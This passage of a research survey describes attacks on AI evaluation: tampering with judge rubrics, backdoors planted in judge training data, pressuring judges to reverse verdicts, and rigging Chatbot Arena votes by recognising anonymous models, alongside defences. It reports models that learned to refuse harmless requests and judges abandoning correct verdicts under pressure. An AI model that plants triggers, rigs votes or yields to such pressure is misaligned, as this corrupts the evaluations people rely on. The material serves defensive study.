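| Benchmark domain | Benchmark domain | 43.1% | 33.7% |
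| Target domain | Target domain | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark domain | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target domain | 43.0% | 34.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics, but results from separate reward models were in the same direction. In one example, a model trained on the edited helpfulness rubric gave a one-word answer where a short explanation would have been more useful. Models trained on the edited harmlessness rubric refused harmless requests.

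The losses on benchmark prompts occurred even though the judge's benchmark accuracy had not fallen. This is possible because a judge can be equally accurate under two rubrics while making errors on different pairs. On UltraFeedback, the judge was wrong on about 27 of every 100 pairs under either rubric. If the two sets of errors didn't overlap, the labels would disagree on about 54 of every 100 pairs. The kind of error also matters, because a model can learn a consistent preference for short answers more easily than it can learn from scattered mistakes.

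*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this damage as irreversible. Restoring the old rubric does not change a model that has already learned from the bad labels, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether retraining on corrected labels would repair it.

### Auditing a rubric change

This attack requires permission to edit the rubric, which an employee, a contractor or the maintainer of a shared evaluation template might have. Someone who supplies examples to an automatic rubric-writing tool might also be able to carry it out, since mislabelled examples misled DeepSeek-V3.

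The attacker also needs to know a lot about the target domain. Ding and colleagues' search used 2,000 labelled target comparisons, half for exploring and half for choosing the final rubric. A developer with a fraction of that data could have detected the drift by measuring accuracy in the target domain before adopting the new rubric. By a rough calculation, 100 labelled comparisons would be enough to reveal the 28-point fall on RMB, and about 1,000 would be enough to reveal the 4.6-point fall on creative writing.

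More benchmarks are a poor substitute for data from the target domain. When Ding and colleagues required rubrics to pass a second benchmark, the fall on Arena's real-world prompts shrank from 9.5 points to 4.3, but the fall on RMB stayed at 27.9. The rubric that caused the RMB fall raised the judge's score on the second harmlessness benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%. The test also favoured the defence, because the search for rubrics was not designed to satisfy the second benchmark.

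A majority vote of three judges reduced the fall by 0.1 to 3.7 points. All three used the same edited rubric, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Showing the judge a few correctly decided examples helped in some cases and made things worse in others.

A developer who keeps every version of the rubric can run the old and new versions on the same target comparisons and count how many verdicts change. This check takes less work and needs no trusted verdicts. A fall of 27.9 points in accuracy means at least 27.9% of the verdicts changed.

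Smaller attacks could be mistaken for routine editing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that safety judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when the policy was deliberately made more lenient, but also changed 6% to 9% when only the placement of exceptions changed. The 9.5-point fall on Arena prompts means that at least 9.5% of verdicts changed, and that minimum is close to the 6% to 9% range. Someone would have to read a sample of the changed verdicts to see whether they share a pattern, such as the shorter answer always winning.

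The saved version should include the whole prompt, not just the criteria. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that a judge became stricter or more lenient when researchers reworded its instructions without changing their meaning. The rewording included changes to how the prompt described the judge's professional experience.

### Planting a trigger in the training data

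Poisoning the training data, by contrast, puts the bias into the judge's parameters, where no reviewer can read it. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a judge a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger and a verdict. The judge behaves more or less normally unless an answer contains the trigger, in which case it gives that answer the top score. Al Masoud and colleagues call *BadJudge* the first formal study of backdoors in LLM judges.

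The attacker contaminates the judge's training data with examples that pair a trigger with a high score, then trains their own chatbot to put the trigger in every answer. Tong and colleagues tried a rare word, a writing style and a type of sentence structure as triggers.

Tong and colleagues also compared three levels of access. With minimal access, the attacker controls only the text of some examples, like someone who posts pages online and hopes that a developer will collect them. They simulated this by adding the trigger to answers that already had the top score. With partial access, the attacker can also change the scores, as a dishonest annotator could. With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison, and can limit the trigger to answers that did not deserve the top score. An insider could have this access, as could someone who publishes a ready-made judge for others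 to download.

The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, trained on 100,000 examples to give scores from 1 to 5. In the main experiment, 10% of the examples contained the trigger. The table shows the average score the judge gave the attacker's chatbot, which was based on Llama-3-8B, on the 80 MT-Bench prompts.

| Attacker's access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
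| Minimal: text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial: text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full: text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

Full access and the rare-word trigger led the judge to give the top score to 93.8% of the answers, up from none. With minimal access, the rare word raised the average score by about a point, and the other two triggers had no effect.

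A likely reason is that the judge can ignore a trigger that appears only in good answers, because their quality already explains the high scores. When poor answers containing the trigger get top scores, only the trigger explains them. More access usually helped, but the style trigger did better with partial access than with full access.

Tong and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, using the rare word and full access. Poisoning 1% of the 100,000 examples raised the average score from 2.03 to 4.54. The share of top scores at that level is 81.2% in the paper's text but 76.3% in its detailed results. The share was 67.5% with 2% poisoned, 95.0% with 5% or 10%, and 97.5% with 20%.

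Poisoning less of the training data did not always make the attack less noticeable. On ordinary answers, the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 45.0% to 22.5% when 1% of the data was poisoned, but did not fall when 10% was. These figures are weak evidence of how hard the attack is to detect, because the test used only 80 prompts and the results showed no steady pattern.

### Pairwise judges and the Chatbot Arena scenario

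Only the strongest version of the attack had a large effect on a pairwise judge. With full access and the rare-word trigger, the attacker's model won 95.0% of comparisons against Gemma-9B, up from 22.5%. With minimal access, its win rate rose only from 18.8% to 31.2%, and with partial access it fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. The style and sentence-structure triggers failed at every level of access.

The full-access attack was also easy to detect. The judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons dropped from 78.8% to 53.8%, so a routine test on clean data would have exposed it.

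These results weaken Tong and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker could corrupt a judge trained on Chatbot Arena data by poisoning 1% of it, or 900 of 90,000 votes. That estimate assumes full access, including control over which examples carry the trigger. An ordinary voter's access is closer to partial, and attacks with partial access did not work on the pairwise judge even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

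### Why merging weakened the backdoor

Filters that look for triggers worked poorly. A perplexity filter flagged 93.8% of the answers with the rare word, but also 82.5% of those without it. A filter that looked for sudden changes in the model's internal activity missed the rare word every time.

Merging worked better. Tong and colleagues took two judges trained from the same base model, one for pointwise scoring and one for pairwise comparison, and averaged their parameters:

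$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pointwise}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairwise}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Developers already merge judges to get one model for both tasks, so the defence takes little extra work. In the full-access, rare-word case, merging lowered the average pointwise score for the attacker's chatbot from 4.90 to 1.62 and the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%.

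Tong and colleagues attribute the effect to dilution. Each judge's parameters are those of the base model plus the changes from training, and averaging two judges halves each one's contribution. Changes that both judges share, such as those for assessing an answer, largely survive. A change found in only one judge is halved and may then be too weak to override the rest of the model.

This explanation is simplest when one judge is clean, but here both had a backdoor. The two backdoors may have reinforced each other only partly because they led to different outputs, a score of 5 in one judge and the letter of an answer in the other. Tong and colleagues did not test this.

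In pairwise comparisons, merging can leave part of the attack's effect in place or make it worse. In the full-access case, merging cut the win rate of the attacker's model from 95.0% to 58.8%, still far above the original 22.5%. In the minimal-access case, it raised the win rate from 31.2% to 46.2%.

An attacker may also prepare for this defence. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes backdoor attacks on language model merging, so a developer who merges in a model from an unknown source to dilute a backdoor could introduce one instead.

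Further training on clean data reduced the share of top scores from 93.8% to 6.3%, but the developer has to know which data is clean. That requires a record of where each example came from, who labelled it, and which examples and starting weights went into each version of the judge. If one source looks suspicious, the developer can retrain the judge without it and see whether any model's scores drop sharply.

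Comparing scores with a second, separately trained judge is a quicker check. In the full-access, rare-word case, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's chatbot an average score of 1.61, while the poisoned judge gave it 4.90. Two unpoisoned judges might differ by a few tenths of a point, but a gap of more than three points on a five-point scale is reason to investigate.

### Disputing a verdict

A person who can reply to a judge may be able to change its verdict without access to its rubric or training data. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and then challenged the verdicts. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some claimed that experts disagreed, and others gave reasons for preferring a named answer.

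The judges were very consistent when nobody argued with them. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

In the first experiment, the challenge always supported the answer that had just lost. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts. In 64% of the reversals that Dutta and Moharir could check against human preferences, the judge abandoned the answer people preferred.

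The judges were more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%). But 68% of the original verdicts were right, so more right verdicts than wrong ones were reversed. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 would change from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, which is why 64% of the reversals were from right to wrong.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found the same weakness in nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most tasks were classifications, such as deciding whether a text was toxic, and the cases were chosen to be difficult. The judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted objections, and 62% to 91% when another language model adapted its arguments over ten turns. Where a correct label existed, 56% to 70% of the changes were away from it, depending on the type of pressure.

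### Why instability is not control

These challenges always opposed the original verdict, so any reversal also gave the challenger the desired result. The judge might have been following the challenger's preference or reacting to being challenged at all. To separate the two explanations, Dutta and Moharir ran a second experiment in which they chose the answer to support without regard to the original verdict, so about half the challenges supported the answer that had already won.

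They used two measures. Persuasion susceptibility is the probability that the verdict changes after a challenge:

$$PS = P(z_{\text{challenge}} \neq z_{\text{first}})$$

Directional steering is the increase in the probability that the judge chooses the supported answer, *t*, compared with a neutral request to reconsider:

$$DS = P(z_{\text{challenge}} = t) - P(z_{\text{neutral}} = t)$$

The judges changed about one verdict in five (susceptibility 0.194). Arguing for an answer did not help it on average. The judges chose the supported answer 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge (steering −0.018).

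The judge had only two answers to choose from, so every reversal moved its verdict either towards the supported answer or away from it. If the neutral verdicts matched the first ones, as they did in the earlier control, these figures imply that out of 100 challenges about 9 moved the verdict towards the supported answer and 11 moved it away. The judge's verdicts were unstable, but the challenger could not control which way they changed. One possible reason is that the judge took the appeal to authority as a sign that experts disagreed, and changed its verdict whichever answer they were supposed to prefer.

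The result is too imprecise to rule out weak steering. It is based on about 600 verdicts, 116 of which changed. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from about −5 to +2 percentage points, and the range would be wider if verdicts on the same pair tend to change together.

It also doesn't protect against a challenger who can see the verdict first. Someone who objects only after losing can only gain from an unstable judge. In the first experiment, where challengers were in this position, 49% of verdicts reversed. The second experiment implies a much lower rate, about 18%, when the supported answer had lost, so the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the experimental setup.

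### Keeping the first verdict

Most LLM judges give a verdict and receive no reply, so this attack doesn't apply to benchmarks like AlpacaEval as normally run. It would matter in a system with appeals, such as automated moderation, or in one where software agents can discuss an evaluation with the judge. Anyone able to send the next message could then attempt the attack, including the developer of the losing model.

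The simplest safeguard is to record the first verdict before anyone can respond and use only that verdict in the ranking. An auditor can check the record by running the original comparisons again. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed their verdicts only 1% of the time when a comparison was repeated, so recorded verdicts that often differ from the reruns would suggest that something besides the original comparison had influenced them.

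A strict rule of this kind also blocks legitimate corrections, and the judges did correct some of their errors. Dutta and Moharir suggest keeping the initial and revised judgments separate and requiring the judge to identify a substantive error before it changes its judgment, but they did not test either measure. A new judge could also compare the disputed answers side by side. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models concede more readily to an objection in conversation than to the same argument in a side-by-side comparison. An appeal process would also need to re-examine wins as often as losses, or it would favor whoever appeals most often.

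Disagreement between judges can help identify which verdicts need review. In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, challenges reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed. *Jagged Judges* found that the size of the majority among its nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would hold than asking one judge repeatedly. A developer can measure disagreement before anyone challenges a verdict and send the cases where judges disagree to people.

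## Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

An attacker can try to change the ranking on Chatbot Arena by voting. The main obstacle is that the site hides the names of the two models until the visitor has chosen between their answers.

Developers gain publicity from a high rank, and other people can profit from it too. According to Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025*, traders traded $6 million in a prediction market on whether Google would have the top-rated model at the end of 2025, with the Arena leaderboard deciding the outcome.

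*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step attack. The attacker first identifies which model wrote each answer, then votes for the target model whenever it appears, or against it to lower its ranking. The researchers told the Chatbot Arena team about the weakness in August 2024, and members of that team became co-authors.

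### Recognising an anonymous model

Asking a model its name is the obvious way to identify it, but Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name. Asking is also unreliable. It worked more than 90% of the time for some of the 22 models in the study, but never for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and models tended to give only a family name, such as Llama, which doesn't distinguish one version from another.

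A model's word choice is harder to hide. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and counted how often each word appeared. They trained a simple statistical classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, to separate the target model's answers from those of other models. Half the answers came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

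Counts of how often each word appeared in an answer identified the seven models that the researchers report in detail with 92% to 96% accuracy on ordinary English prompts. Even the length of the answer gave 63% to 78%. The models were easier to tell apart on prompts about maths or coding and on prompts in languages other than English. With the best prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

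These figures assume that the attacker has already collected answers to the same prompt. A classifier that must work on any prompt is less accurate. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) gave classifiers pairs of answers to real Arena prompts, in which one answer came from the target model. Classifiers using word counts identified GPT-4o 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%.

Cho and Kim then built a stronger detector. They trained a small model to imitate the target, then blended its parameters with those it had before the training to produce a partial imitation. The detector, a language model with 3 billion parameters, learned to score the target's real answers above the imitations, and the imitations above other models' answers. It identified GPT-4o 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every pair. Accuracy was still 88% to 99% without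 the prompts, so the detector was relying mainly on how each model writes.

Developers who want to promote their own model can more easily recognise its answers. They can look up an answer in their logs, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. They can also see the probability that the model gives to each next word. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) used those probabilities to check whether an answer consisted mostly of words that the target model was likely to produce. For three small open models, this method recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other answers to it.

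Image leaderboards face the same problem, since *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) found that image generators are recognisable too.

### From recognition to a higher rank

To estimate how many votes an attacker would need, Huang and colleagues simulated the attack on top of 1,670,250 past Arena votes, which 477,322 people had cast on 129 models. They counted votes separately from interactions, which are the prompts the attacker sends. An interaction leads to a vote only if the attacker recognises the target model in one of the two answers. The simulation assumed that this recognition was right 95% of the time.

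| Target model and starting rank | Final rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd | 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

There are far more interactions than votes because the site has so many models. Each battle (the site's name for a comparison) includes two models, so if the site picks evenly among 129 models, each appears in 2/129 of battles, or 1.55%. Over 45,000 interactions, that is about 698 appearances, close to the 696 votes in the simulation.

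The match also suggests that the vote count leaves out false alarms. If the classifier wrongly reported the target in 5% of the other 44,300 battles, the attacker would cast about 2,200 more votes for the wrong models. Those votes would be spread over many models and mostly cancel out, but they would give a moderator more votes to notice.

The attack still works with an imperfect classifier. To raise LLaMA-13B by 50 places, the attacker needed 1,246 votes and 80,000 interactions with a classifier that was always right, and 1,383 votes and 100,000 interactions with one that was right 90% of the time.

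The number of votes a model already has matters more. GPT-4o's rating was hard to move because the model had 77,509 votes, whereas LLaMA-13B had 2,443. If a model had won 500 of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, 50 rigged wins would raise its rating by about 17 points. If it had won 10,000 of 20,000, the same 50 wins would raise it by less than one point.

The site has since collected many times more votes, so a simulation on 1.7 million votes can't show how many an attacker would need today. But new models still start with few votes. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

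New models also appear more often, because the site needs votes on them quickly. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a model had five times the ordinary sampling weight until it reached 3,000 votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 prompts to the site in October 2024, two days before two versions of a model called Yi-Lightning were released, and those versions wrote 20% of the answers. Someone promoting one of the two would have seen it in about one battle in five, so 696 votes would have taken about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000.

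### Votes between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears leaves more than 98% of battles unused. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) shows how to use those battles too. The Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's score.

Suppose that a target, T, has met only model X, and its rival, R, has met only model Y. T beat X in 60 of 100 battles, R beat Y in 62 of 100, and X and Y won 50 each against one another. The fit can compare T with R only through this chain:

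$$s_T - s_R = \ln\frac{60}{40} + \ln\frac{50}{50} - \ln\frac{62}{38} \approx -0.08$$

R therefore leads by about 15 points on the leaderboard scale. Five more votes for X against Y change the middle term to ln(55/50), or about 0.10. This puts T about 2 points ahead, with no new votes on T or R. On the real leaderboard, each model has many opponents, and a single vote has a much smaller effect.

Min and colleagues designed two attacks around this, both called omnipresent rigging. In every battle, a classifier guesses which two models are competing, and a program chooses the vote, or abstention, that helps the target model most. One version refits the ranking with each possible vote and picks the one that most improves the target's score relative to the model just above it. This version needs the site's past votes, while the other estimates each vote's effect from the public scores alone.

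They tested both versions on six open models, using about 1.7 million past votes. After 20,000 new battles in which the attacker knew every model's name, rigging votes across all battles raised the target by about 10 places on average, while voting only in the target's own battles raised it by about 4.

Min and colleagues count all 20,000 battles as votes, even those in which the target-only attacker abstained, while Huang and colleagues would call the 20,000 battles interactions. The target would appear in about 310 of them, so the 4-place rise took roughly 310 votes in Huang and colleagues' sense. Huang and colleagues needed similar numbers, 381 votes and 24,000 interactions, to lift LLaMA-13B by 4 places.

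All-battle rigging therefore achieves more per battle, but the attacker may have to vote in thousands of battles instead of hundreds. It also remains more effective under less favourable conditions. The table shows the average number of places gained after 20,000 battles. The target-only attacker abstains when the target is absent.

| Condition | Target-only | All-battle, past votes | All-battle, public scores |
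|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't identify the models in half the battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other people cast 100,000 votes meanwhile | 4 | 10 | 8 |

In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, Min and colleagues used a trained classifier to guess which model wrote each answer, instead of relying on known names. Rigging votes in all battles raised four target models by an average of 5 places when the attacker used past votes and 3 when the attacker used public scores. Rigging only the target's battles gained about 2 places, even with perfect recognition. On the live site, the classifier recognised 22 to 30 of the 30 answers collected from each of three models.

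Cho and Kim found the same trade-off between votes and interactions in a simulation using about 140,000 Arena battles released in July 2025. An attacker who voted only for OpenAI's o3 needed 45,800 interactions and 1,618 votes to move it from fifth place to first. An attacker who also voted against the three highest-ranked models needed only 22,200 interactions, but 3,066 votes.

Better recognition helped less consistently. Llama 4 Scout went from 45th to first in 64,700 interactions with Cho and Kim's detector, compared with 85,200 with word counts. For o3, both methods needed the same number of interactions.

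### A few influential votes

Some votes affect the rankings far more than others. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes was enough in one dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

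Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the influence of each vote separately. They gave vote *n* an adjustable weight, *w*, and calculated how quickly the fitted scores, θ, would change with it:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\theta}}{\partial w_n} = -H^{-1} g_n$$

Here *g* describes how strongly and in which direction the vote pulls the scores, and *H* describes how firmly all the votes together hold the scores in place. The program removes the votes with the largest estimated effect and refits the ranking to check that the order has changed. On a laptop, this took under three minutes for about 50,000 votes.

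*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top model. A dash means the search found no way to do it with changes amounting to 5% of the dataset.

| Dataset | Total votes | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
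| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | – |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | – |

The Chatbot Arena dataset is the same size as the one in which Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to remove only two votes. Both searches are approximate, so a result of five means that removing five votes is enough, but removing fewer might be too.

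Reversing a vote usually has more effect than removing it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. But a visitor to the site can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models appear, so the count of three is a poor estimate of what an outside attacker would need. It is better evidence of how close the top two models were, since three mistaken clicks could have decided first place.

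Thirty random changes barely altered the overall ranking in the Chatbot Arena dataset. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a model had to overtake another by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

MT-Bench was much harder to disturb. It took 46 reversals, or 1.4% of its votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. But the size of the gaps between models also matters, because a few votes can't close a large gap. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that experts are the reason.

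Influence estimates can also make rigging more efficient. In simulations, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed an average of 74 votes to move a chosen model just into or out of the top group, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method. An operator could use the same estimates to find the votes that decide a close ranking and inspect them before publishing the ranking. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes a ranking can withstand.

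### Careless voters

Rankings can also shift because people vote without reading. Zhao, Rush and Goyal took a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models and replaced some of them with random choices. When they replaced 10%, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. At 1%, only Mistral-7B moved, by two places.

Deliberate votes had a larger and more predictable effect. Changing 10% of the votes to favor one of the three models raised that model's rank by at least four places in every case.

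Nobody knows what share of real voters are careless, but some seem to choose without much reason, judging by the votes on bare greetings that Jung and colleagues examined.

Disagreement with other voters isn't a reliable sign of carelessness. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree completely. A filter that removed unusual votes would therefore remove many honest ones, and an attacker could avoid detection by voting on subjective prompts.

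Honest voters may agree more about which models are better overall than about any one pair of answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal therefore suggest comparing each voter's ranking of the models with everyone else's. They also suggest asking voters to give a reason, which might discourage careless votes but would add work for every honest voter.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of rigging as

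$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the most that one account can perform, and the three values of *c* are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. An action can be a vote or an interaction, depending on what the site limits. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, which leaves the classifier as the main expense.

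The classifier cost at most $440. For each of the researchers' 200 prompts, the attacker buys 50 answers from each of 10 proprietary and 20 open models. Each set of 50 costs about 13 cents from a proprietary model and 5 cents from an open one, for a total of about $2.20 per prompt.

A rule against repeated prompts would force this attacker to prepare a new prompt for every interaction. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 45,000 interactions, so at $2.20 each, the cost would rise to $99,000.

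That figure applies only to an attacker who trains a separate classifier for every prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier identified the right model out of 25 for 79% of prompts it had not seen, and Cho and Kim's detector also handles new prompts. A developer promoting its own model may not need a classifier. The rule would also reject honest visitors who ask the same thing. LMArena's policy in May 2025 was milder and only thinned out very common prompts, such as the most frequent 0.1%.

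A login requirement makes rigging harder because an attacker has to obtain many email addresses or phone numbers, while an honest visitor needs only one and usually has it already. However, some people may leave the site, or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. In May 2025, LMArena was still planning a login system and described it as optional. An optional login would do little to prevent rigging if votes from visitors without accounts still counted in full.

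Rate limits lower *m*, but how much they hinder an attacker depends on whether they cap prompts or votes. If each account could send 100 prompts, 45,000 interactions would require 450 accounts. If each account could cast 100 votes, the 696 votes would require only seven accounts. LMArena's policy describes a daily limit on votes from each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), not on prompts.

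Min and colleagues argue that such limits could stop target-only rigging, because moving up one place may take more than 10,000 votes as they define them. But in Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving LLaMA-13B up one place took 10,000 interactions and only 126 actual votes. A limit on votes is therefore a stronger defence against all-battle rigging than against target-only rigging.

A site can use CAPTCHAs, which try to distinguish people from software, on every interaction. LMArena uses Google's reCAPTCHA on each chat and each vote, alongside Cloudflare's bot protection. An attacker can pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs, but then has to pay for all 45,000 interactions.

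Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested these barriers on the live site on 13 October 2024. Their program sent 100 prompts, read the answers and submitted votes without being blocked. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the ranking. The experiment didn't show whether the site later discarded the votes, or whether the program could have submitted thousands more.

### Detecting rigged votes

A site can also look for people whose votes are improbable. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability that an ordinary visitor would have made each of a user's choices, *x*, and combine them into a score:

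$$T = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary visitor})$$

A high score means the user's voting record is surprising. To set the threshold, the program simulates ordinary visitors who cast as many votes as the user, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated visitors score at least as high.

This likelihood test detected attackers who supported the target and voted at random in other battles. It failed against attackers who used the public leaderboard to vote like everyone else whenever the target was absent. Min and colleagues had similar results. The test detected the version of all-battle rigging that uses past votes. But when that attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version based on public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.

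The test also needs a long voting record for each user. The 477,322 people in Huang and colleagues' data cast an average of 3.5 votes each, which is too few to reveal much. An attacker could stay near that average by spreading 696 votes over about 200 accounts. Flagging the most unusual 1% of users would affect about 4,800 people even if every user were honest.

Huang and colleagues tested a defence against attackers who vote according to the published leaderboard. The site adds random noise to the ratings it shows and keeps the true ones private. Attackers who follow the published order then vote differently from real visitors, and a test can detect the difference. More noise made attackers easier to catch but also moved more models out of their correct places on the public leaderboard.

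Min and colleagues also tested a simpler check, which ignored a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. Against an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, this removed 80% of the target's rise in rank. An attacker can evade the check by voting randomly in those battles, but random votes make the attacker easier to detect with the likelihood test.

Their last defence filtered individual votes rather than voters, which makes it harder to evade with extra accounts. It discarded any vote against a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past results, was above a set threshold. With the threshold at 70%, all-battle rigging still raised the target model by 6 or 7 places, and target-only rigging raised it by 3. At 90%, the filter made almost no difference.

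Stricter filtering would distort the ranking in another way. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, a 70% threshold removes all the honest votes for the weaker model. The stronger model then wins every remaining battle, so a ranking fitted to those votes would exaggerate its lead.

### Incidents and changes to the site's rules

All of these attacks took place in simulations, except for the 100 tie votes. In a note to Huang and colleagues' paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena wrote that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is limited reassurance, because the tests in the same paper could not detect an attacker who imitated ordinary voters.

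A forum user claimed to have rigged Arena votes and made money by betting on the result. The platform replied that its defences would have filtered out such votes. Neither claim has been confirmed.

In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By 30 April 2026, it promised to release only a fraction of the data it collected, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

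Publishing every vote would let outsiders look for suspicious patterns and find the votes that decide a close ranking. It would also give an attacker the past votes that the stronger form of all-battle rigging requires, and make noisy scores useless, because anyone could calculate the true ones. Publishing only some of the votes makes both auditing and rigging harder. Outside researchers can't fully check the leaderboard and have to rely on Arena to find rigging in the unreleased votes.

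## Stating how many forged votes a ranking can withstand

A voting site can calculate how many rigged votes its conclusions would survive, even though it can't be sure of catching every one. In *Certified Corruption Budgets* (October 2026), Hamed Khosravi and Xiaoming Huo of Georgia Tech attach such a number, which they call the corruption tolerance, to each claim that one model beats another. With a tolerance of 70, a leaderboard would state that model A is better than model B unless attackers forged more than 70 of the votes comparing the two.

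### What ordinary confidence intervals assume

Arena publishes a confidence interval around each model's score and uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could plausibly hold. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The ranking code LMArena released publicly calculates the same kind of interval.

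These intervals show how much the scores might change with a different sample of voters, assuming every vote is genuine. Forged votes shift the interval in the direction the attacker wants. They also tend to narrow it by adding to the total number of votes, so a rigged score can look more certain than an honest one.

The intervals also assume a single calculation, after a number of votes chosen in advance. People check leaderboards repeatedly, and each check is another chance for random variation to mislead them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models taking the same test and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, even though the simulation involved no cheating. An attacker who watches the standings can wait until the target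 model is close to a significant lead by chance, then add the few votes it still needs.

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The method comes from game-theoretic statistics, which measures the evidence against a hypothesis by the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field.

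Here the hypothesis is that model A is no better than model B. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on A before every vote. Let *W* be 1 if A wins the vote, 0 if B wins and ½ for a tie. After *t* votes the gambler's wealth is

$$K_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \left(1 + \lambda\left(W_s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where λ, a number between 0 and 2, sets the size of the bet. At λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

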